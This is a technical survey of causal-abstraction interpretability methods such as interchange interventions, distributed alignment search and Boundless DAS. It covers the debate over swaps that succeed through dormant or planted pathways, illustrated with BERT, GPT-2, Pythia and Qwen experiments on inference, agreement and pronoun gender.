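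A swap is most informative when it should produce an output that neither input produces by itself. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it starts by adding the first two. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the ordinary outputs are 6 and 15, but moving the second input's partial sum into the first run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A patch that carried over the finished answer would give 15. In the agreement algorithm above, no swap should produce a new output, so a place that held only the chosen verb form would also pass its test.

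### Lexical entailment and negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the term "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "A man is in a taxi" entails "A man is in a car", but "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

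A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data correctly labeled 94.4% of the pairs without negation but 2.2% of those with it, as if "not" made no difference. After further training on negated pairs, its accuracy was 90.0% on negated pairs with new nouns. Three other models scored between 93.5% and 96.2%, but lost much of their accuracy on ordinary inference data.

The hypothesised algorithm stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable called *lexrel* and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". Suppose the base is the pair about plants and flowers, and the source is the pair about the taxi. Replacing the base's *lexrel* value with the source's changes it from "general to specific" to "specific to general". Because the base contains "not", the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

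Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places in BERT, consisting of the two nouns and the token BERT uses for classification at each of the 12 layers. Probes could decode *lexrel* at 34 of them. After trial swaps, they chose the most promising place, the second sentence's noun in layer 3, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. The largest sets had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸.

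The researchers concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". "Partially" is an important qualifier because the largest set contains under 4% of the data and only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. Random output is also an easy baseline to beat, because a network could treat similar nouns alike without following a general rule. But larger sets may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one place in full. The researchers ran swaps only on BERT, so the experiment can't show whether the other three models solved the task in the same way.

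### Same answers, different internal structure

The 2021 paper compared two networks on MQNLI, a harder inference dataset whose sentences combine quantifiers such as "every" and "no" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. The algorithm is structured like a syntax tree: it first compares matching words in the two sentences, then computes the relation between larger phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and finally between the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested one phrase relation at a time.

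BERT and a bidirectional LSTM reached 99.99% and 99.42% accuracy on the training data. On new examples, BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. For each network, the researchers took 1,000 examples it had answered correctly and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs at each location. For almost every phrase relation, they found a sizeable set of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm under every swap. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. Correct answers alone therefore did not show whether a network had the hypothesised structure.

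The swaps also located relations more precisely than probes did. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best place to swap was layer 4 at the first sentence's adjective, and only a few other places worked. Probes found the same relation almost everywhere, even when the researchers measured selectivity.

Both networks had also trained on labels for the smaller phrases. Without these labels, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment shows that BERT used relations it had been taught to label, not that it discovered them. The labels alone weren't enough, since the LSTM had them too, but BERT also had the advantage of pretraining.

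The measure was lenient because each set needed only one pair for which the swap should change the answer. This excludes locations that don't affect the network's answer, but most of the other successes could still be swaps that should not change the answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) later described BERT's representation of these relations as partial and proposed training the network to match the algorithm under swaps.

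### What causal abstraction requires

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal values has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. An alignment defines this correspondence by pairing each variable X in the algorithm with a part of the network and a function τ that maps that part's values to values of X. For the variable NUMBER, τ might map all hidden states on one side of a boundary to "plural" and all those on the other side to "singular".

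Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the relation for a network L and an algorithm H. For every input x and every intervention that sets internal values I to i, it must be true that

τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result (left side) give the same outcome as translating the input and the intervention and then running the algorithm (right side). Many different hidden states can count as "plural", so the algorithm can leave out most of the network's detail and still satisfy the equation.

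In the 2021 paper's proof, "every intervention" has a narrower meaning, because τ translates an intermediate state only if the network produces that state for some example in the dataset. Swaps insert only such states, so if every swap succeeds, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network for that dataset and alignment, but not necessarily for other inputs or states.

The definition also does not limit how complicated the alignment may be. The experiments on inference swapped whole hidden states, while later ones used rotations. The 2023 definition of a swap allows any invertible function, and in 2025 researchers disputed whether to accept non-linear ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) notes that several related definitions exist, with no consensus on when to use each. The framework is broad enough that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues,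 2023) describes activation patching, mediation analysis, concept erasure and learned masks as forms of it.

### Variables spread over several units

Swapping a whole hidden state moves everything in it, while swapping single units can miss a variable that is spread over several. Suppose a state has two units, number lies along r = (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read a positive component along r as plural and a negative one as singular. The base state is (1, 2), whose component along r is 2.2, as in the earlier projection example. The source state is (−1, 0.5), whose component is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. The base is therefore plural and the source is singular. Swapping only the first unit gives (−1, 2), and swapping only the second gives (1, 0.5). Both have a component of 1.0 along r, so the later layers would still read "plural". To swap number alone, one replaces 2.2 with −0.2 and leaves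 the rest of the base state unchanged:

(1, 2) + (−0.2 − 2.2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.44, 0.08)

The swap leaves the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) at 0.4. Copying the entire source state would have changed that component to 1.1 and altered whatever it encodes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap:

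1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Pick a base and a source, and run the algorithm with the variable swapped. Its output is the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two hidden states by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, reverse the rotation and let the network finish.
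5. Adjust R to make the target output more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

In the example, R has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). It turns the base into (2.2, 0.4) and the source into (−0.2, 1.1). With k = 1, the swap gives (−0.2, 0.4), and reversing the rotation gives (−0.44, 0.08).

With several variables, each gets its own group of dimensions and can take its value from a different source. If Proj_j keeps only the group for variable j, and Proj_0 keeps the dimensions that belong to no variable, the new state is

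h′ = R⁻¹( Proj_0(R h_b) + Σ_j Proj_j(R h_{s_j}) )

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the algorithm's:

Σ_{b,s} CE( N(h′), A(b, X ← s) )

The network's weights never change. R is trained on labels, as a probe is, with the algorithm supplying the labels, but unlike a probe it can succeed only by changing what the network's later layers produce. Even so, critics argued later in 2023 that a learned swap could work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

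### Relations and the words they relate

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model trained on MoNLI, at the classification token. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, it reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that stores both *lexrel* and whether the sentences contain "not". The nearest alignment with individual units reached only 51%. (The paper also compares DAS with a brute-force search over groups of units, but it prints the same nine scores for this experiment and an unrelated one, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

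The researchers then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for *lexrel* and could split it into one part for each noun's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the apparent relation was a "data structure" holding two words, although the 100% result seems to confirm that BERT computes the relation between the nouns and stores it.

Both results can be true because swapping both nouns also swaps the relation between them. More generally, a place that holds everything needed to compute a variable can pass the test for that variable, even if the network computes it later or never computes it as a separate step. In the agreement example, swapping the word vectors for "keys" and "child" could change the verb in the predicted way, even though the network has not yet extracted number from either. A place with high IIA for NUMBER may therefore store the whole noun, unless a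 further test rules this out.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. DAS found the two "same or different" variables, one for each pair, with an IIA of up to 100%. Within the subspace for the first pair, however, IIA for the identity of the first object was only about 51%, close to chance, so the network had apparently kept the relation but not the objects' identities.

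These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation and from the best of three runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. The researchers also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, which they interpret as a sign that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But it could raise IIA in networks with hidden layers far larger than their 16-number input, which suggests that it might do the same in language models, whose hidden states are also very large.

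### Boundless DAS

DAS needs the number of dimensions k in advance, and trying every value is too slow for a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made it learnable. In their Boundless DAS, each variable occupies the rotated dimensions between two adjustable boundaries, b_j and b_{j+1}. Dimension k now takes part in the swap to the degree

M_j(k) = σ((k − b_j)/β) × σ((b_{j+1} − k)/β)

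where σ is the same function as in learned masks. At first β is large and the edges are soft, so training can shift the boundaries gradually. As β approaches zero, M_j(k) approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a task in which it had to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two given prices. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly and so can't be distinguished by their ordinary answers:

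| What the algorithm stores | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA with a learned rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two prices as a single interval | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The swap results clearly support the first two algorithms but don't distinguish between them, as expected, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one. A failed search doesn't prove that the structure is absent, because the network might encode the variable non-linearly or the researchers might not have thought of the right algorithm.

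The rotation contains 16.8 million numbers, so it could fit chance patterns in the training pairs. On a randomly initialised model of the same architecture, the method reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). The score fell to 0% when the researchers changed the prompts without retraining the rotation. In Alpaca, a rotation learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. A rotation learned for "yes" and "no" worked almost as well when the answers became "True" and "False". Such transfer is better evidence than a high score on the original task. None of these experiments tested syntax, but the CausalGym benchmark applied DAS to it in 2024.

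### What a partial score can mean

Real networks rarely reach 100%. A score such as 80% can't be interpreted on its own, because the baseline depends on how often a swap should change the output, and the network's errors usually limit how high the score can go.

The score is also an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the target as an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps. For n independent random swaps, the true IIA lies within

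√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Researchers who try many places and report the best need a wider margin. Dividing δ by the number of places is a simple correction, and for the 36 places in BERT it raises the margin to 6.0 points. This bound is conservative, but it also assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. For those who watch the score and stop when it looks good enough, Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid at every stopping point.

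The choice of swaps can matter far more than sampling error. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Even a precise average may not show where a hypothesis fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) develop the older idea of looking for sets of examples that match the algorithm. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, search for groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

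One test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three variables is true half the time. A place aligned with the final answer had an IIA of about 78%, but the groups showed that it tracked only o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is o₃, so swaps between such inputs work. More generally, a swap always succeeds if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. If the values differ, it succeeds only when the source's o₃ is true, which is half the time. The expected IIA is therefore 62.5% + 18.75%, or about 81%, close to the measured value. A fairly high IIA can come from a place that holds a different variable from the one in the hypothesis.

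The same could happen with agreement. A network that relied on the number of the nearest noun would match the subject-based algorithm on every source sentence without a misleading noun. Li and colleagues recommend using only inputs that the network gets right, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. Here, that would remove exactly the sentences on which the two algorithms differ, so the subject-based algorithm would score 100% even though the network doesn't use it.

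Grouping is more informative when the groups have a recognisable cause. In a task where Gemma 2 had to find one of ten people mentioned in a text, the hypothesis that it tracks the person's position worked for the first three and the last, but not for those in the middle. Results are harder to interpret in a task about the languages spoken in different cities, where the aligned subspace in a Llama 3.1 model had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so even a subspace with no effect on the model's output would score 100% there. The high scores therefore do not show that the subspace is highly faithful within these groups, as Li and colleagues describe it. Swaps between cities with different languages are more informative, and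 these mostly failed.

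## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not use, from 2023

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a learned direction can produce the predicted output through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. A swap that changes the verb as predicted is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the swapped subspace.

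Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, and would choose "are" if it were positive and "is" if it were negative. It is 0 for every ordinary sentence, so the model must get the subject's number from somewhere else. Take the source state (1, 0), the base state (−1, 0) and the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 times v to the base:

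(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now positive, and the verb changes to "are". Copying the whole source state would not have changed the verb, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same effect on later layers. Swapping either number alone would also have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected and the second dormant. The first makes the component along v differ between singular and plural sentences, and the second turns that difference into a change of verb. DAS is trained to find whatever direction makes the swaps succeed, so it does nothing to avoid such a combination. Testing on new sentences would not expose the problem either, because the swap works for every pair in this example.

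### A direction in an unused layer of GPT-2

An MLP's hidden layer contains many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP expands the hidden state from 768 numbers to 3,072, then multiplies the result by a matrix that reduces it to 768. The 3,072-dimensional space therefore has a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions that cannot affect anything outside the MLP.

Makelov and colleagues returned to the sentences about Mary and John, in which GPT-2 must predict the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to find a single direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They searched inside layer 8's MLP, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

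They then repeated each swap using only the part of the direction that later computation can read. For the MLP, the output matrix determines that part exactly. In the residual stream, every direction can be read by at least one later component, so they defined the readable part as the 192 dimensions that the three name-mover heads use to compute where they attend.

| What the swap replaced | Average loss of preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
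| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part of it | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part of it | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Replacing the MLP's activations along the direction found there removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, but replacing all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Only the attention heads already known to send the position signal wrote different values along this direction for the two name orders.

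In another test, they ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one and added the change that the swap caused in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such directions can exist because of the MLP's place in the network rather than what it has learned. In the larger GPT-2 XL, single directions inside MLPs could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again vanished without the unreadable part, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

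Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input includes the property, so some direction inside the MLP that does not affect its output will correlate with the property. Its output matrix can also write along the direction that the later component reads. If one head writes the subject's number to the residual stream and a much later head reads it, every MLP in between could contain a direction that seems to control the verb.

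They acknowledge that one could also describe the model in the two-number example as using both (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both directions vary with the subject's number and affect the verb, but their effects cancel on ordinary sentences. However, they find it implausible that so many layers would contain strong signals that cancel exactly, especially since random weights produce the same result.

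### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that natural variation in hidden states generally includes some that does not affect the next layer, so even a faithful direction will usually have a component with no effect on that layer.

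Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third unit obviously carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping in the source's value for that unit gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the unit's direction that does not affect the output, the swap gave only 1.8. The direction therefore failed the test, even though the test's inventors consider it faithful.

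This result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues used the readable part of (0, 0, 1) at its reduced length, as (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the whole line that the readable part spans, which means scaling it to length 1, and that swap gives 5 again. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because a network with one output reads only one direction, here (0, 2, 1), and every readable part lies along it. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction in this network. GPT-2 is a better network for the test because its MLP output has 768 dimensions.

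Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly, so they interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. A loss of preference can be large without changing any prediction. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the rest on the wrong name, the model loses half of its preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer on its own. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected this direction before drawing a false conclusion from it.

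The objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction could match a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which was tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

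The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents the position signal. Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what evidence for a direction is sufficient. Wu and colleagues ask for high IIA with a nontrivial algorithm on examples not used in training. Makelov and colleagues also want the effect to survive without the unreadable part, and independent evidence of which components write to the direction and read from it. The two-number example would meet Wu and colleagues' standard perfectly, even on new sentences, so only Makelov and colleagues' standard can show what a model uses on ordinary inputs.

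If changing one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, that is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the route was dormant. The whole state may carry other information that opposes the change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

### States that no sentence produces

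The swap in the two-number example creates the state (0, 1), which no sentence produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing part of a state often has this result.

Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), taking the first number from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc because it is √2 r from the centre. In general, every such swap stays inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its units can take. A convex set with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If two units depend on each other, some swaps will therefore leave the set, though not necessarily most. Replacing the whole state at one position inserts a natural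 state there, but its combination with the states at other positions may still be new.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move a model's internal states from natural ones. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they tested mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to a state, and the reconstructions that sparse autoencoders produce. They also tested Boundless DAS on the earlier price-comparison task. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

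They call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, or if it changes a value without crossing a boundary that matters. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect them, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of the state. A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a model's output may not care which route the intervention takes.

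They built a small network to show the second kind. Class A has the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This is 0 for all four states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit is now 0.5, and the network outputs "A" because of that unit alone. For the other class B state, the same edit works through a unit that class A normally uses, so one method can succeed by different routes on different examples.

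An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. At a context value of 0.8, the network normally never chooses C, but it does after the same edit. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this.

To keep swaps closer to natural states, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. If a swap should turn a plural subject into a singular one, the target h_CL is an average of natural states that have the singular value and otherwise match the base. For the swapped state ĥ, the penalty is

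L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε L_CL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. On the price task, small values of ε reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. On an artificial dataset, replacing the DAS loss with a penalty on only the causal directions reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. Across 30 alignments trained on such data, those that stayed closer to natural states also worked better on new classes (R² = 0.73). The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway.

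### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which successful swaps used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen2.5 7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", and pronoun gender, as in "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he".

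A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP along a direction u and computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any test prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes u·x past the threshold activates it. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. The first added new units, the second drove one existing MLP unit, and the third spread the drive over 64 existing units. The fourth spread it over 128 units but clipped each to its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

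They could then switch off the planted units and rerun any intervention. If an intervention that had succeeded before now failed, it had worked through the planted units, which the model does not otherwise use.

Measures of distance from natural states were poor at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more unusual than a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones. The highest score on the agreement task was 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was often enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while genuine successes needed larger changes. These results weaken the case for judging an intervention by how far it moves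 the hidden state.

Their own test looks at later layers instead. It reruns the intervention while forcing each later MLP unit, at the last position, to stay within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer. The score is the share of a typical decision margin that this removes:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

LD is the logit difference after the intervention, and the median is over ordinary prompts. If a swap gives a logit difference of 5, clamping changes it to −1, and the median size is 4, the score is 6/4, or 1.5.

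For the first three kinds of pathway, the test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. The scores are high partly by design, because those pathways push single units outside their natural range and clamping undoes that. The clipped pathways are a fairer test, and on them the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen then repeated the test after moving each later layer's activations onto a local approximation of its natural states. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but the score stayed near chance for gender in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57). They regard the clipped case as unsolved.

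### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table gives the share of its successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin, across the three kinds that are visible in single units:

| Model | Pronoun gender | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
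| Pythia, 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS apparently takes whichever route is easier to exploit. Liu and Chen attribute the lower figures for agreement in GPT-2 to the model's strong natural signal for number. The clipped pathways, which are the hardest to detect, were also harder for DAS to use. They accounted for fewer successes, 6% to 25% on gender and 7% to 38% on agreement. All the pathways were artificial and deliberately strong, so these figures don't show how common such shortcuts are in real models.

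In a stricter test, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the 32 directions along which the hidden states vary most, as well as the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contained all of the genuine signal, any success had to come from other directions. On gender, the restricted DAS succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with the three visible kinds of pathway, mostly through the planted units.

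Penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On gender, it reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the visible pathways.

The results were more reassuring in the models without planted pathways. For patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical margin under clamping. In the larger Pythia model, restricted DAS succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases when only one of the main directions was excluded, and none of those 2,232 successes failed the test. The genuine signal probably spans more than one direction.

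Qwen was the exception. With one direction excluded, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on agreement depended on units outside their natural range, and with four excluded, 47 of 155 did. This is about 30% of the successes, but restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of attempts. All the suspicious cases occurred at the last token, where ordinary DAS produced 2 such cases in 808 successes. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the mechanism cannot be confirmed without a planted pathway, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

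Such cases were nearly absent elsewhere, but the tests could have missed some. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units went out of range, but at most 2.6% when the units stayed in range. The clamping also ignores attention heads and earlier positions. All these interventions were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to intervene. The results therefore support that advice, but they don't show how common misleading directions are inside MLPs.

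### Controls for a study of syntax

Suppose a researcher learns a direction for the subject's number at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and swapping the value along it changes "are" to "is". The easiest check is to replace the whole hidden state at the same place with one from "The key to the cabinet". If that has no effect on the verb, the learned direction probably works through a dormant route. For a direction inside an MLP, the researcher should also remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and repeat the search with random weights.

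The test sentences should include constructions that were not used to learn the direction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* learns a direction from all but one of a set of constructions and tests it on the one left out. This guards against a direction that fits only particular words or templates, but a direction that works through a dormant route would still pass if that route serves several constructions.

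Reporting how far an intervention moves the hidden state is still useful, mainly to rule out gross damage. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the changes with natural variation and with equally large changes at the next token, where the effect on the model's stated confidence was very different. The second comparison is more useful, because it shows that size alone can't explain the effect. A cosine above 0.99 between the original and altered states is weaker evidence, because the cosine between two natural states in that study was usually 0.997 or higher.

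Clamping later units to their ordinary range tests the route more directly. A study that uses this test should plant a pathway in the same model and check that the test detects it. Otherwise, a negative result could mean that the test is insensitive. For agreement, the ordinary range should come from sentences that lead to the same verb form, preferably not the ones used for the swaps.

The most informative check, and the most laborious, is to find the heads that write the subject's number along the direction in ordinary sentences and the components that read it when the model chooses the verb. A dormant direction would fail the first step, because no component writes a different value along its readable part for "keys" than for "key".

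## Interchange interventions applied to syntax and reference, from 2024

Most early interchange interventions tested logical inference, arithmetic or price comparisons. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied them systematically to grammar, with a benchmark of 29 English tasks. It adapted 28 tasks from SyntaxGym, an older collection that tests whether a model expects the grammatical continuation of a sentence, and added one on pronoun gender.

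### From minimal pairs to swaps

A swap needs two grammatical sentence beginnings that require different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (next word "is") and "The authors near the senators" ("are"). BLiMP's pairs are unsuitable because one sentence in each is ungrammatical. SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, so Arora and colleagues split the items into matching slots and recombined the pieces to get enough pairs for training.

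In each layer and slot, they changed the base state b along a single direction a of length 1, using the source state s:

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

This is the swap along r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. They compared seven ways of choosing a. DAS trains it to make the source's next word probable, while a linear probe simply supplies its weights. They scored each swap by the log odds-ratio

log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p′(y_s)/p′(y_b) ]

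where y_b and y_s are the right next words for the base and the source, and p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the model prefers "is" by 9 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 4 to 1 after it, the score is ln 36, or about 3.6. Unlike IIA, the score also rewards swaps that leave the preferred word unchanged. Weakening the preference for "is" from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1 scores 1.1.

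For each task, they took the best slot in every layer and averaged over layers. These are the results for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over tasks:

| Source of the direction | Score | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two average states | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
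| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's idea of selectivity to interventions. They kept the sentences but replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give", then subtracted the score on this arbitrary task from the score on the real one. DAS lost its large lead on this measure, and the probe was more selective than DAS in all the models they tested with 160 million parameters or more.

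A probe is trained without the output words, so its direction is the same for "dog" and "give" as for "is" and "are". Swapping along that direction can make the wrong arbitrary word more likely, which is how the probe's selectivity can exceed its raw score. DAS learns a new direction for the arbitrary words. Its success with them shows that it can find a direction for almost any output, which is a reason to distrust a high score by itself, but does not show that its direction for "is" and "are" is wrong.

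### How the mechanisms develop during training

Arora and colleagues then applied DAS to versions of the same model saved earlier in training. One task involved negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a suitable context, often a negation. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs "some". In the fully trained model, information about negation passes from the first word to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in late layers.

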